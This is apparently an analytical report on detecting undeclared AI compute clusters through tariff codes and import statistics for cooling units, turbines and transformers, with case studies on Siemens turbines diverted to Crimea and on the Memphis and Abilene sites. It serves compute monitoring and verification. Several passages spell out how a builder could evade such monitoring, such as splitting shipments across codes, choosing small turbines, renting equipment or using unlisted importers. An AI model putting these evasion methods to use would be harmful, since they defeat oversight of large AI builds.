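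A builder could keep CDUs out of heading 8419.89 in the same way. Suppose a local workshop assembles the cluster's 100 CDUs from imported components. It buys 100 heat exchangers at $25,000 each, 200 pumps at $8,000 each and 100 control cabinets at $15,000 each. Customs then records $2.5 million under 8419.50, $1.6 million under 8413.70 and $1.5 million under 8537.10. The other $4.4 million of the CDUs' $10 million price covers local steel, pipes and labor, so it does not appear in import data. If the same components arrived together as a complete kit, customs would normally classify them as CDUs, because tariff rules treat an unassembled machine like an assembled one.

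The table lists the likely codes when each item arrives separately. Several are only the usual choice, since design details can change the result.

| Equipment | Likely code | Other goods under the code |
|---|---|---|
| CDU | 8419.89 | Temperature units for chip factories, fishmeal machinery |
| Cold plate for a processor | probably 8473.30 | Memory modules, circuit boards |
| Chiller that only cools | 8418.69 | Ice machines, drinking-water coolers |
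| Chiller that can also heat | 8418.61 | Heat pumps for buildings |
| Air-conditioning unit for a server room | 8415 | Air conditioners for homes and offices |
| Heat exchanger | 8419.50 | Heat exchangers for refineries and dairies |
| Water pump | 8413.70 | Pumps for farms, factories and waterworks |
| Chilled-water store with its pump | 8479.89 | Machines with no heading of their own |
| Control cabinet | 8537.10 | Low-voltage switchboards |

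A simultaneous rise in all nine rows could still come from a chip factory. Cold plates for processors would best distinguish AI compute from a chip factory, but they are among the hardest items to separate from the other goods under their tariff code.

### Lines that isolate something useful

Some tariff lines do separate out one type of cooling equipment. US code 8414.59.15 covers fans used mainly to cool microprocessors, computers or telecommunications equipment. It excludes ventilation fans for barns and offices, which removes a large source of confusion. But it includes fans for ordinary desktop computers and misses any fan that arrives inside a server. It is less useful for the newest clusters because liquid cooling replaces many of their fans.

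Japan has a line for larger equipment, code 8418.61-300, which the Japan Tariff Association lists for liquid chilling units, with quantities in both items and kilograms. If each of the cluster's 30 chillers weighed 20 tonnes, a shipment of all 30 would add 600 tonnes to the line, and the high average weight would distinguish them from small units of a few hundred kilograms. An analyst could then estimate cooling capacity from weight, with the same kinds of error as for transformers. However, the code falls under the subheading for heat pumps, so a chiller that only cools may be recorded elsewhere.

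The European Union gives cooling towers, which it classes as plant for direct cooling, their own code within 8419.89. Refindustry, a trade publication, lists that code as 8419 89 10 and puts heat exchangers under 8419 50 80. Cooling towers help make large data centers recognizable from above, so an unexplained rise in their imports could give satellite analysts a reason to search, though power stations and chemical plants buy them too. A CDU wouldn't share the cooling tower code because it cools indirectly, keeping the liquid for the chips separate from the building's water.

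None of these codes records cooling capacity, but a tariff can. According to Treayo, the Philippines divides some reversible air conditioners by capacity at 21.10 and 26.38 kilowatts, which are sizes for a shop or small office. A one-megawatt CDU handles about 38 times the larger figure, so a useful code for data centers would need much higher bands.

### New codes in 2026 and 2028

The United States can add such bands without waiting for an international agreement. A committee with members from the U.S. International Trade Commission (USITC), the Census Bureau and customs decides on new ten-digit statistical lines. USITC's *Statistical Reporting Numbers Under Consideration* (2026) lists the requests before the committee that spring. They include lines for truck bed covers and separatory funnels, but none mentions data centers or liquid cooling.

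USITC's *484(f) Committee Changes to the HTS and Schedule B* lists the changes that took effect on July 1, 2026. The committee created no line for data-center cooling in chapter 84, but it changed the CDU's code when it gave heating mantles their own line. It deleted 8419.89.9585 and moved heating mantles to 8419.89.9510 and the remaining machines, including CDUs, to 8419.89.9590. A program that tracked only the old code would show CDU imports falling to zero in July. The code for DeepCoolAI's chilled-water store also changed, from 8479.89.9599 to 8479.89.9597, when the committee gave machines that prepare biological samples their own code.

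Quantity under the CDU's new tariff line is recorded in number of machines, not kilograms, so an analyst can't calculate an average weight from that figure to distinguish a CDU of a tonne or more from the 160-kilogram unit for a chip factory. US statistics include shipping weights for sea and air cargo, but a CDU from Mexico would probably arrive by truck.

The same set of changes shows how quickly the government can add a tariff line. Heating mantles were a new request in the spring and had a separate line in July. The committee also divided inverters, which convert direct current to alternating current, into six bands by capacity, with the highest boundary at one megawatt. It could presumably divide CDUs in the same way, by the heat they handle, if a company or government agency asked for it and importers could easily report the information.

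An international code would take longer. The World Customs Organization (WCO) has finished the next edition of the Harmonized System, which takes effect on January 1, 2028. The new edition adds 428 subheadings and deletes 172, according to the WCO's *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028*. The WCO's summary of the main changes covers goods such as vaccines, dietary supplements and plastic waste, but not data-center cooling. Revisions normally come every five years, so if the detailed text doesn't list CDUs separately, the next chance for a common six-digit code would be around 2033.

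Some chiller codes may change in 2028. WCO's *Amendments to HS 2027* (2022), a presentation from when the organization still expected the revision in 2027, lists heat pumps among the environmental proposals. MLex's *USITC requests public input on 2028 tariff code report adding major revisions* (2026) also mentions heat pumps in its summary of the US draft. A new division could help analysts separate reversible chillers from other heat pumps, or it could just break the existing data series in two. Federal Register's *Recommended Modifications in the Harmonized Tariff Schedule* (2026) schedules the USITC's report to the president for December 2026, so the US version isn't final yet.

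A dedicated CDU code would remove the fishmeal machinery and most of the chip-factory equipment from the baseline. Suppose a country's known data centers need 400 one-megawatt CDUs in a year, and the country records 500 imports under the new code. The extra 100 would be enough for the cluster, including its spares. But if the known sites bought 20 percent more than expected, they would account for 480, leaving only 20 unexplained.

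Like any import total, the new tariff line would not show the buyer, the site or any CDUs made domestically. It would probably also miss CDUs built into a larger system that customs classified as a whole. A cluster of air-cooled H100 servers needs no CDUs, so a builder could stay out of the import data by accepting older or less dense equipment. The line would begin with no historical data, so an analyst would need several years to learn how much its imports normally vary.

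## Siemens gas turbines diverted to Crimea, 2015–2017

Equipment may end up at a different site from the one the buyer named when ordering it, as happened with four gas turbines from the German company Siemens. A Russian state company bought them for a power station at Taman, in southern Russia, where European firms could lawfully supply them. In the summer of 2017 they turned up in Crimea, the Ukrainian peninsula about 16 kilometers from Taman that Russia had annexed in 2014. European Union sanctions barred European companies from supplying energy equipment to Crimea.

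The case did not involve computing, but a builder who planned to power an AI cluster with gas turbines could likewise buy them lawfully for one site and then move them to another.

### Gas turbine codes

A gas turbine burns fuel to spin a shaft, which drives a generator. A turbine shipped without its generator falls under HS 8411.81 if its power is 5,000 kilowatts or less, and under 8411.82 if it is more. Parts for turbines of any size fall under 8411.99.

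A turbine and generator shipped as a complete set fall under heading 8502, which sorts sets mainly by engine type. Diesel sets have three size classes, and the top class starts at only 375 kVA. Sets with spark-ignition engines, including those that burn gas, fall under 8502.20, and wind turbines fall under 8502.31. Gas-turbine sets share 8502.39 with steam-turbine sets, and this six-digit code has no size classes.

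The European Union divides 8411.82 further, at 20 and 50 megawatts. Britain kept the EU's numbering when it left, and uktradeinfo's *Gas turbines of a power > 50.000 kW* gives the top class as 8411 82 80. Russia uses the same boundaries, according to the Russian customs reference site IFCG. Its *Code 8411 82 200* covers turbines from 5 to 20 megawatts, *Code 8411 82 600* covers those from 20 to 50 megawatts, and *Code 8411 82 800* covers everything larger. American exporters use a single code for all non-aircraft turbines above 5 megawatts, according to Base's *Schedule B 8411.82.80.00*. The table compares three sizes, including the 35-megawatt turbines of the earlier 100-megawatt cluster.

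| System | 10 MW turbine | 35 MW turbine | 200 MW turbine |
|---|---|---|---|
| HS, six digits | 8411.82 | 8411.82 | 8411.82 |
| EU and Britain | 8411 82 20 | 8411 82 60 | 8411 82 80 |
| Russia | 8411 82 200 | 8411 82 600 | 8411 82 800 |
| United States, exports | 8411.82.80.00 | 8411.82.80.00 | 8411.82.80.00 |
| Complete set with generator (HS) | 8502.39 | 8502.39 | 8502.39 |
| Imported as parts (HS) | 8411.99 | 8411.99 | 8411.99 |

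Four turbines in the European top class must total more than 200 megawatts, while four in the American export line could total little more than 20. Neither class has an upper limit. Slides from Siemens' Russian business list models of up to 567 megawatts, so four turbines in the European class could exceed 2,200 megawatts. A builder could avoid subheading 8411.82 by using 25 turbines of exactly 5 megawatts, plus spares, to cover the cluster's 125-megawatt load. These would fall into uktradeinfo's class for turbines of 5,000 kilowatts or less, which also includes much smaller machines.

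### Where the turbines were built

Technopromexport, a subsidiary of the Russian state corporation Rostec, bought the four turbines in March 2015, according to UNIAN's *Turbines Siemens supplied to Russia could re-emerge in occupied Crimea*. The seller was Siemens Gas Turbine Technologies, a joint venture owned 65 percent by Siemens and 35 percent by the Russian company Power Machines. Each turbine could produce 187 megawatts, for a total of 748 megawatts, enough for about six of the 100-megawatt clusters.

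Accounts differ on where the turbines were built. According to the Reuters report in Fox Business' *Siemens turbines delivered to Crimea despite sanctions*, the joint venture made them at its factory in St. Petersburg. But according to SAT.1 Regional's *Freispruch in Prozess um Turbinen-Lieferung auf die Krim* (2026), German prosecutors later alleged that a company sold four gas turbines to a Russian firm for almost €112 million between November 2015 and January 2016, for shipment through Hamburg's port and then St. Petersburg to Taman. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/1417* (2017) contains support for both accounts. Its preamble mentions an original sale by a company established in the EU, while its annex names the Russian joint venture as the supplier.

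Both could be right if the factory finished machines that came largely from Germany. It opened in June 2015, and a Siemens presentation (2018) lists machining, welding, rotor assembly and final assembly among its work. The Russian slides put the turbine's local content at over 30 percent in 2016, so foreign suppliers could still have provided most of it. Siemens said in a July 2017 statement that the delivery for Taman took place in the summer of 2016, which leaves about half a year after Hamburg for the work in St. Petersburg.

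Final assembly in Russia is therefore the most likely explanation, but it isn't certain. The €112 million comes to €28 million per turbine, or about €150 per kilowatt. That may be the price of the finished turbines rather than the value of the goods that passed through Hamburg.

If the turbines left Germany complete, German export statistics should have shown four items worth about €112 million going to Russia under 8411 82 80. As with CDUs, the same code would normally cover a complete kit or an incomplete turbine that already had the essential character of a finished one. Components sent separately for the factory to assemble would fall under 8411.99, which would not show the number of turbines or their power.

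The parts figures would also understate the capacity. Suppose the four finished turbines cost €112 million and the local share of 30 percent applies to that price. The imported components would then be worth about €78 million, and an analyst using €150 per kilowatt would estimate roughly 520 megawatts instead of 748. According to Siemens, the local share had risen to 62 percent by 2018. At that share, the same turbines would add only €43 million to imports, and the analyst would estimate 284 megawatts.

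Spare parts would push the estimate the other way. Siemens and Power Machines had made 35 turbines of the same class in Russia before the new factory opened, and those turbines need replacement blades and other components. A factory that assembles several turbines a year also has a steady, lawful need for parts, so a rise in these imports would suggest only that it had plenty of orders.

Assembly in Russia can also change the turbines' recorded country of origin. Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian-made turbines were supplied to Crimea* quotes the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, as saying that "Turbines whose country of origin is Russia were supplied to Crimea". Customs rules usually assign a product to the country where its last substantial processing took place. If the work in St. Petersburg was substantial enough, Peskov's claim could be correct for customs purposes, even though the turbines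 were a Siemens design with many imported components. An analyst using trade statistics to follow German turbines would then be unable to trace them beyond the St. Petersburg factory.

### The last 16 kilometers

The turbines went from Taman to Crimea by water. Russia regards Crimea as its own territory, so it would have treated the journey as domestic, with no customs border to cross. Ukraine also claims Crimea and could call the arrival an import, but it had no customs officers in the ports. Neither country's import statistics would have shown the turbines arriving in Crimea, so comparing the two countries' trade records, known as mirror statistics, would not have revealed the transfer.

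The turbines also changed owners inside Russia, from the original buyer, OAO VO Technopromexport, to OOO VO Technopromexport, a separate company with almost the same name. The Council of the European Union lists both at the same Moscow address and dates the second company's registration to May 8, 2014, less than two months after the annexation. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Siemens chose to ignore the obvious* (2017), the first company went bankrupt and tried to auction the turbines half a year after it had sold them to the second.

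Rostec later said the turbines in Crimea were "bought second hand" and modernized by Russian specialists (Bushuev, 2017, *Siemens sees itself as a victim in the Crimean affair*). Siemens doubted that there was a market for used turbines of this kind. Rostec's claim could be technically true, because the second Technopromexport bought the turbines from the first.

A domestic resale produces no customs declaration, so even a shipment-level record from the winter of 2015–16 would have named, at best, the first Technopromexport or the joint venture's factory. The importer could have filled in every field correctly, because the turbines were bound for the Russian mainland and went there first.

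### Two years of warnings

On June 30, 2015, before the turbines had passed through Hamburg, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that they were for two new power stations in Crimea. The Moscow Times' *Russia to Buy Gas Turbines for Crimea From Siemens Subsidiary* (2015) cites an unnamed government official and a person close to one side of the deal. Reuters published a similar report in August 2016, based on three unnamed people. Siemens "categorically denied" it, according to KHPG, a Ukrainian human rights group.

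Siemens told Bushuev that it saw the first reliable signs of a breach only in September 2016. Construction at Taman had stopped, so Siemens halted its remaining deliveries. By then the four turbines had reached the customer. Technopromexport complained about the missing parts that November and, according to Euromaidan Press, called in the police to get them. In March 2017 Siemens was still telling reporters that the turbines were for Taman.

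On July 5, 2017, Reuters reported that two turbines had arrived at the port of Sevastopol, citing three people with knowledge of the delivery. One of them identified the model, which only Siemens and its subsidiaries make. Euromaidan Press' *Powering the Anschluss* reproduces a Facebook image comparing objects unloaded at Kamyshov Bay, in Crimea, with the Siemens model. DW's *Russia appears to deliver more Siemens turbines to Crimea* (2017) notes that by July 13, two Reuters reporters had also seen similar equipment on the dock at Feodosia, another Crimean port, but could not independently confirm its maker. Later that month, Siemens accepted that all four turbines had gone to Crimea. On August 4, the EU sanctioned three people (officials and managers) and three companies.

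The turbines' location was confirmed two years after a newspaper's warning and about eighteen months after the shipments through Hamburg. People involved in the project supplied most of the evidence. Trade statistics could have confirmed that Russia had bought large turbines, or parts for them, which nobody disputed, but the purchase was equally consistent with a power station at Taman or in Sevastopol.

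The buyer's name was more informative, because Technopromexport was also building the two Crimean power stations. Anyone who knew both facts had a reason to watch where the turbines went. The stalled construction at Taman was an even stronger clue, and satellite images could have revealed it. The same check would work for an AI cluster. If someone imports turbines for a named factory or power station, an investigator can use satellite images to see whether anyone is building it.

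### What Siemens changed

Siemens announced that it would halt deliveries of power equipment to state-controlled Russian customers under existing contracts. Before any future delivery, it would confirm that the customer could install the equipment at the agreed site. Siemens would then control the transport, and its own staff would place the equipment on its foundation. These steps would have prevented the customer at Taman from holding uninstalled turbines, as it had for about a year.

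Moving a turbine after installation is possible but expensive. When Siemens asked a Russian court to impound the turbines, it argued that removing them once installed would take considerable time and money, and that getting them back would be "difficult if not impossible". The court refused, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Court once more rejects Siemens request to impound turbines supplied to Crimea*. The same difficulty would discourage diversion of a turbine already installed at its declared site, but less so for the trailer-mounted turbines that some AI sites rent, which are built to move.

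Siemens also decided to sell its minority stake in Interautomatika, a Russian maker of control systems for power plants, and to end a license agreement with Russian companies. Siemens said it was trying to stop the installation in Crimea, but Interautomatika had been helping with it, according to *Firm part-owned by Siemens hired to help install turbines in Crimea* (2017), a Reuters report carried by Daily Sabah.

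Withholding parts and service delayed the project but didn't prevent it. Siemens said the turbines without the rest of its equipment were like a car with only a motor. Technopromexport said it had bought additional equipment and adapted the turbines with Russian know-how, according to Hromadske's *Russian Company Admits Supplying Siemens Turbines to Annexed Crimea*. In June 2018, about a year after the turbines arrived, Russia's energy ministry announced the first test of one of them, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Test-Fires Sanctions-Busting Crimea Turbine* (2018).

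### A seller's knowledge and a statistician's

Siemens knew far more about the turbines than any statistics office could. It knew the buyer, had a contract that specified the site, and expected to help install and maintain the turbines. It could also see that work at Taman had stopped. Siemens told Bushuev that it had not ignored the risk of diversion and had worked to prevent it. Even so, it first saw signs of diversion that it considered reliable about fifteen months after Vedomosti's report.

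Unlike a statistics office, a seller also has a commercial reason to accept a customer's assurances. What individual employees knew became the subject of a criminal case. Reuters' *Germany charges five with helping illegal turbine sales to Crimea* (2024) reports Hamburg prosecutors' allegation that five people knew the real destination when they helped export the turbines. The court sent two of them to trial and found insufficient evidence against the other three, and prosecutors appealed that decision, according to Duane Morris' *Germany*. In January 2026 the court acquitted the two, a managing director and a head of sales, because it was not convinced that they had acted intentionally. junge Welt's *Turbinenlieferung auf Krim* (2026) notes that the verdict was not yet final. The acquittal does not settle whether a more suspicious seller would have stopped the delivery in 2015.

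The turbines were easier to follow than a hidden cluster's equipment would be. Russia had publicly promised Crimea new power stations, so reporters knew where to look. Turbines of this size were also scarce. Bushuev writes that no Russian company could build one independently, and that Rostec had failed to reach a deal with an Iranian manufacturer that had a Siemens license. The builder of a hidden cluster who bought five 35-megawatt turbines for a real factory and later trucked them across the same country would have more suppliers to choose from, and reporters would have no announced destination to watch.

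## Rented, converted and refurbished power equipment in Memphis and Abilene

Some of the power equipment at the largest American AI sites may have left no trade record, unlike the Siemens turbines, which probably left one, as complete machines or as parts, before their unrecorded move to Crimea. Elon Musk's company xAI started its Colossus data centers in the Memphis area on temporary gas turbines. Crusoe Energy Systems, which builds AI data centers, brought a new substation in Abilene, Texas, into service when three of its five transformers were temporary. Both sites are publicly known, so permits, contracts and customs records show fairly well what equipment the builders used, and how much of it import statistics could have revealed if the builders had kept the sites secret.

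### Gas turbines on both sides of the state line

xAI's plans for Memphis became public in June 2024. It built the first cluster, Colossus 1, in 122 days, according to Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, who put the site at about 300 megawatts. Utilities rarely connect a load that size so quickly, so xAI brought in gas turbines. The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* describes them as a stopgap until the grid could take over.

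xAI ran as many as 35 turbines for about six months before it applied for air permits in the winter of 2024–25, according to Wittenberg (2025), in *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which opposed the turbines, put their combined capacity at up to 421 megawatts, or 12 megawatts each. That would supply more than three of the earlier 100-megawatt clusters.

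In July 2025 the county allowed xAI to install 15 permanent turbines with a combined capacity of 247 megawatts. *xAI gets permits for 15 natural gas generators at Memphis data center* identifies the model as the Solar SMT-130 and cites SELC's finding that eight of the same model were already running. Solar Turbines is a Californian manufacturer, so these were probably bought or rented domestically. The eight account for about 132 of the 421 megawatts. The origin of the turbines that make up the other 289 megawatts is unclear, and some may have entered the country years earlier for another customer.

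The second site, Colossus 2, gets power from turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. An unofficial compilation of permits and letters, *Primary documents*, dates the first three turbines to August 1, 2025. 512 Pixels' *xAI Receives Approval to Run Natural Gas Turbines in Southaven* reports that Mississippi let an xAI subsidiary run turbines without an air permit for up to 12 months. The state later permitted 41 turbines totaling 1.2 gigawatts, and roughly 20 were already running by then, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. If those 20 were of average size, they could produce about 585 megawatts.

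Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues name Solaris Energy, a Houston company that rents out mobile turbines, in their account of the site. A rental company may import a turbine once and then rent it to several customers in turn. The import record shows at most the rental company's name, and later moves between customers leave no trade record. The Memphis and Southaven totals may count some turbines twice, because xAI could have driven them from one site to the other.

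Aerial cameras were much better than trade data at finding these turbines, because a running turbine gives off heat whether its owner bought it, rented it or moved it from another state. Floodlight's *A different set of rules* reports that SELC's thermal images, released in April 2025, showed more than 30 turbines at the first site. *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* (Belanger, 2025) reports that imaging showed 24 on site when the county issued its permit for 15 that July.

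### Two thousand tonnes of Chinese transformers

The transformers did leave an import record. Oligarch Watch's *Musk’s AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware* found that CTC Property LLC, an xAI affiliate, had imported at least eight shipments from China since October 2024, weighing 2,218 tonnes in total. The shipments included transformers above 10 MVA and others between 650 kVA and 10 MVA.

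The weight of xAI's shipments gives a rough idea of the load they could serve. By the three-quarter rule, if an 80 MVA main transformer weighs 100 tonnes, a 2.5 MVA unit transformer weighs about 7.4 tonnes. The 100-megawatt cluster's three main and 72 unit transformers would then weigh about 835 tonnes. xAI's shipments weighed 2.7 times as much, enough for about 330 megawatts if the mix of sizes was similar.

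That is close to the 300 megawatts of Colossus 1, but the match could easily be a coincidence, because some of the transformers may have gone to Colossus 2 and xAI also bought from another supplier. The number of packages, 1,069, can't be used as a count of transformers. The packages average 2.1 tonnes, while the smallest transformer in those codes should weigh about 2.7 tonnes, so many of them must have held radiators and other parts.

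With the cluster's mix of sizes, 2,218 tonnes is about 200 transformers. That is about 2.5 percent of the 8,000 Chinese units mentioned earlier, a count that Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* attributes to Wood Mackenzie. xAI's shipments also arrived over a longer period than that count covers, so an analyst with only the national totals would have had no reason to think of Memphis.

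The importer, CTC Property, had also applied for the turbine permits in Memphis, according to BTW Media, so anyone who searched for the company would have found the site. A more careful builder could have used an importer not named in any local permit.

The other supplier was Hyosung. *Elon Musk-founded xAI could purchase large order of transformers* (Surrett, 2025) reported a possible large order in May 2025, and Oligarch Watch later wrote that xAI had publicized a purchase. Hyosung's Tennessee factory is in Memphis, so a transformer built there for Colossus would not appear in the import figures.

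### Batteries from Tesla, turbines from Korea

xAI also uses Tesla's Megapacks, which are battery systems in containers. Tesla has received about $890 million from xAI and Musk's rocket company SpaceX since 2023 for vehicles and batteries, according to SMM's *Tesla Sold $890 Million Worth of Products to SpaceX and xAI* (2026), including $131 million for Cybertrucks in one year. That leaves at most $759 million for batteries. Tesla assembles Megapacks in the United States, so xAI's purchases were probably domestic, but Tesla may have imported the cells.

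Even complete imported batteries would be hard to pick out in the trade statistics. The United States imported 215,942 tonnes of lithium-ion batteries in the second quarter of 2026, according to S&P Global's *US lithium-ion battery imports rebound in Q2 despite trade friction* (2026). A site that imported 100 containers of 38 tonnes each in one quarter would account for less than 2 percent of that total. Ordinary trade had raised imports by 26 percent from the previous quarter, a much larger change.

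The turbines that xAI has ordered from Doosan Enerbility, a South Korean manufacturer, are much easier to detect. Each can produce 380 megawatts. Doosan announced an order for two in October 2025 and another for three that December, without naming the buyer. Musk confirmed in January 2026 that xAI had bought all five, according to The Korea Times' *Doosan chair heads to US*. Asia Business Daily's *Doosan Enerbility Secures Additional Order for Three Gas Turbines* reports that the first two are due by the end of 2026, the third in 2027 and the last two in 2028.

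The October order was Doosan's first gas turbine export, according to Asia Business Daily. South Korea's earlier export figures therefore include no Doosan gas turbines, and two machines of this size should stand out when they ship. But Doosan announced the order more than a year before the delivery date, so an investigator who waited for trade data would learn of it more than a year late. The data could still confirm that the turbines had left Korea and perhaps reveal a delay.

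Doosan has since announced seven more gas turbines for an American data-center company, with monthly deliveries from May 2029, according to Asia Business Daily's *Doosan Enerbility Secures Additional Gas Turbine Export to US*. It also has an order for two steam turbines in the 370-megawatt class. Asia Business Daily's *Doosan Enerbility Rises 3% on First U.S. Steam Turbine Order* names xAI as the presumed buyer of the steam turbines and links all 12 gas turbines to xAI. Musk confirmed only the first five gas turbines, without saying where they would go.

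### Temporary transformers in Abilene

The Abilene campus, which OpenAI uses, began as a bitcoin project. The city made an agreement with the developer Lancium in 2021, and Lancium broke ground at the end of 2022, according to CommercialSearch's *Crusoe Builds AI Data Center in North Texas*. Crusoe launched its AI project there in June 2024 and in March 2025 started a second phase that was to bring the campus to 1.2 gigawatts (Raffetto 2025, *Crusoe Begins Second Phase of Abilene Data Center, Adding Six Buildings*).

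Crusoe had promised speed, but large transformers were the obstacle. *America's AI boom hits a transformer crunch* (Forgash and Rathi, 2026) reports waits of up to five years, while AI companies want delivery in less than 18 months. Crusoe ordered much of its electrical equipment early, some of it before new trade barriers took effect. ServerNews reports that Crusoe also makes some of its own switchgear, which would appear in import figures only as components, if at all.

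Forgash and Rathi also write that Crusoe refurbished old transformers from closed power plants as a stopgap. They don't say how many there were, what their ratings were, or where they went. Transformer Technology and ServerNews repeat the claim, but both rely on the same Bloomberg reporting.

The best evidence that some of this equipment went to Abilene comes from Mortenson, the contractor that built the substations. Its *Abilene Data Center Development* describes a 200-megawatt substation begun in May 2022. In the second half of 2024, Mortenson expanded it with a main transformer from a nearby substation. It then built a one-gigawatt substation with five main transformers, three of them temporary units to be used until the permanent ones arrived. The first transformer went into service in December 2025, and the whole substation was live by March 10, 2026. Mortenson expected to finish replacing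 the temporary units by October.

The three temporary transformers at Abilene fit well with Crusoe's refurbishing of old transformers as a stopgap. But Mortenson doesn't say where the three came from, and Crusoe could have rented them or borrowed them from another project. Refurbished transformers were probably used at Abilene, but this is not confirmed. The 2024 relocation is better documented, though that transformer came from a working network and not necessarily from a closed plant.

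A power plant's step-up transformer is a plausible substitute, because a data center can run it in reverse to lower the voltage. A 600-megawatt coal unit typically has about 700 MVA of transformer capacity. The transformers from two such units could supply a one-gigawatt campus if their voltages suited the site or a workshop could rewind them.

If the three permanent transformers that replace the temporary ones come from abroad, they may appear in import data after the substation is already running at full capacity. An analyst who mistook them for new construction would add about 600 megawatts that the campus already had. Meanwhile, Crusoe or the owner of the temporary transformers can send them to another site, again without a trade record.

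Abilene also has its own gas plant. According to *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* (Saxena, 2026), Crusoe built it with 300 megawatts of turbines to supplement the limited grid supply. Saxena does not make clear who made the turbines.

### What import data could have shown

The table classifies the main items. Each transformer in the one-gigawatt substation is listed at 200 megawatts, a fifth of the total. The figure of about 100 megawatts for the relocated transformer is an assumption. Transformers carry power that turbines or the grid supply, so adding the rows would overstate the size of a site.

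| Date | Equipment | Approximate capacity | Likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Memphis area** | | | |
| From mid-2024 | Up to 35 temporary turbines | 421 MW | Rental or domestic move |
| From October 2024 | Chinese transformers | 330 MW of load | New import |
| 2025 | Hyosung transformers | Unknown | Domestic purchase or new import |
| By 2025 | Tesla batteries | Unknown | Domestic purchase |
| July 2025 (permit) | 15 Solar turbines | 247 MW | Domestic purchase |
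| From August 2025 | About 20 temporary turbines | 585 MW | Rental or domestic move |
| Late 2026 to 2028 | 5 Doosan turbines | 1,900 MW | New import |
| **Abilene** | | | |
| From May 2022 | First substation | 200 MW | Unknown |
| Late 2024 | Relocated main transformer | 100 MW | Domestic move |
| December 2025 to March 2026 | 3 temporary main transformers | 600 MW | Domestic move or rental, probably refurbished |
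| December 2025 to March 2026 | 2 permanent main transformers | 400 MW | Unknown, probably new imports |
| By October 2026 | 3 replacement main transformers | 600 MW | Unknown, probably new imports |
| By September 2026 | Gas plant | 300 MW | Unknown |

Rentals and domestic moves account for about 1,000 megawatts of turbines around Memphis, assuming no turbine is counted twice, and 700 megawatts of transformers in Abilene. None of the equipment is documented as a used import.

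Import data could not have shown any of the documented equipment before either site was public. xAI's first known transformer shipment came about four months after the Memphis announcement, and Abilene's first substation came a year after the city's agreement with Lancium. If the relevant date for Abilene is instead June 2024, when the AI project began, the first substation was already under construction. Import data could have shown at most 200 of the 1,300 megawatts of main-transformer capacity before that date, or about 15 percent. Even that would require the substation's transformers to have been imported, and at the time they would have appeared to be for a bitcoin mine.

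If both owners had kept quiet throughout, import records would have revealed more, but late. xAI's temporary turbines were running about three months before the first known shipment of transformers. In Abilene, at most 600 of the 1,300 megawatts (46 percent) could have appeared as imports before the large substation was fully in service.

### How statisticians treat used and rented goods

Most machinery codes in the Harmonized System cover both new and used goods, although the system has separate codes for electrical scrap and for a few used goods, such as worn clothing and used tires. A refurbished 80 MVA transformer falls under 8504.23, the same code as a new one, and a used gas turbine falls under the same code as a new turbine of its size. The customs declaration may describe the goods as used, but the published totals do not show this.

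The United Nations manual *International Merchandise Trade Statistics: Concepts and Definitions 2010* recommends counting goods that add to or reduce a country's stock of material resources. It therefore excludes goods admitted only temporarily, unless they come in for processing. It also excludes goods under an operating lease, in which the owner keeps most of the risks and rewards of ownership. It includes goods under a financial lease, because the user takes on most of those risks and rewards. If the type of lease is unclear, statisticians may treat a lease of a year or more as financial.

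"Temporary" equipment can therefore still count as an import. E&E News reports that more than 30 turbines powered the first Memphis site for more than a year. If xAI had hired them from a Canadian company under a single lease of that length, a statistician following the manual could have counted them as imports. A six-month lease would probably have kept them out of the statistics, and a builder could try to keep them out for longer by renewing it. Countries apply the manual differently, so an investigator has to check the rules in both the importing and the exporting country.

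A low price for used equipment makes any estimate based on value too low. Suppose a builder imports a used 300 MVA transformer for $1.5 million. At the earlier reference price of $25,000 per MVA, an analyst would estimate its capacity at only 60 MVA. By the three-quarter rule, the transformer would weigh about 270 tonnes, and an analyst working from that weight would estimate 300 MVA. The price of less than $6 per kilogram would then be a reason to suspect that the transformer was used.

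During a shortage, that clue can disappear, because a buyer may pay as much for a used transformer available now as for a new one delivered in three years. The declared value also depends on where the transformer is refurbished. It includes the cost of the work if a foreign workshop does it before export, but only the lower price of the old transformer if the builder imports it first and repairs it locally.

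### Old engines and closed plants

Import records may not show that an aircraft engine will be used to generate power. PROENERGY (2026), a Missouri manufacturer, is to deliver 13 aeroderivative generating sets, whose turbines are based on aircraft engines, to Crusoe by summer 2027. Each set has a capacity of 50 megawatts, and the projects are not named. PROENERGY has built such sets around engine cores from retired airliners, though its announcement doesn't specify whether Crusoe's will contain any. If it imported an old airliner engine, customs would normally record a turbojet under 8411.12, along with the many engines that airlines send abroad for repair or resale. The finished generating set would be a domestic product.

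Four of these sets could run the 100-megawatt cluster with one in reserve, and Crusoe's order would be enough for three such clusters. A one-gigawatt site would need 20 sets before any spares, one and a half times as many as Crusoe will receive in more than a year. A secretive builder could probably obtain four without drawing much attention. An order for 20 or more would take up much of a small supplier's output, and other customers would notice the longer wait.

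Other suppliers are adding mostly new machines to the market. SemiAnalysis reports 800 megawatts of American data-center contracts for Wärtsilä, a Finnish maker of ship engines, and a 1.2-gigawatt contract between Crusoe and the aircraft developer Boom Supersonic. Wärtsilä's engines would appear in trade data as new imports if they came from its European factories. Boom's would be new American turbines based on an aircraft-engine design, so they would not appear in import data.

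Used batteries are still a small source. In Nevada, old electric-car batteries and solar panels power some of Crusoe's modular data centers. Crusoe and Redwood Materials (2026) describe the system as the largest of its kind when it opened in June 2025, at 12 megawatts and 63 megawatt-hours. They plan to expand the project to 20 megawatts. The cluster would need about ten of the original systems, and a gigawatt site would need more than 80. Both would also need a power source to charge the batteries.

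Closed power plants offer far more capacity, especially if the developer builds at the plant instead of moving its equipment elsewhere. Fortune (2025) describes plans for an AI campus at Homer City, formerly Pennsylvania's largest coal-fired plant, where the developers valued the existing grid connection. They still need new gas turbines, but they can reuse the power lines and perhaps some transformers in place.

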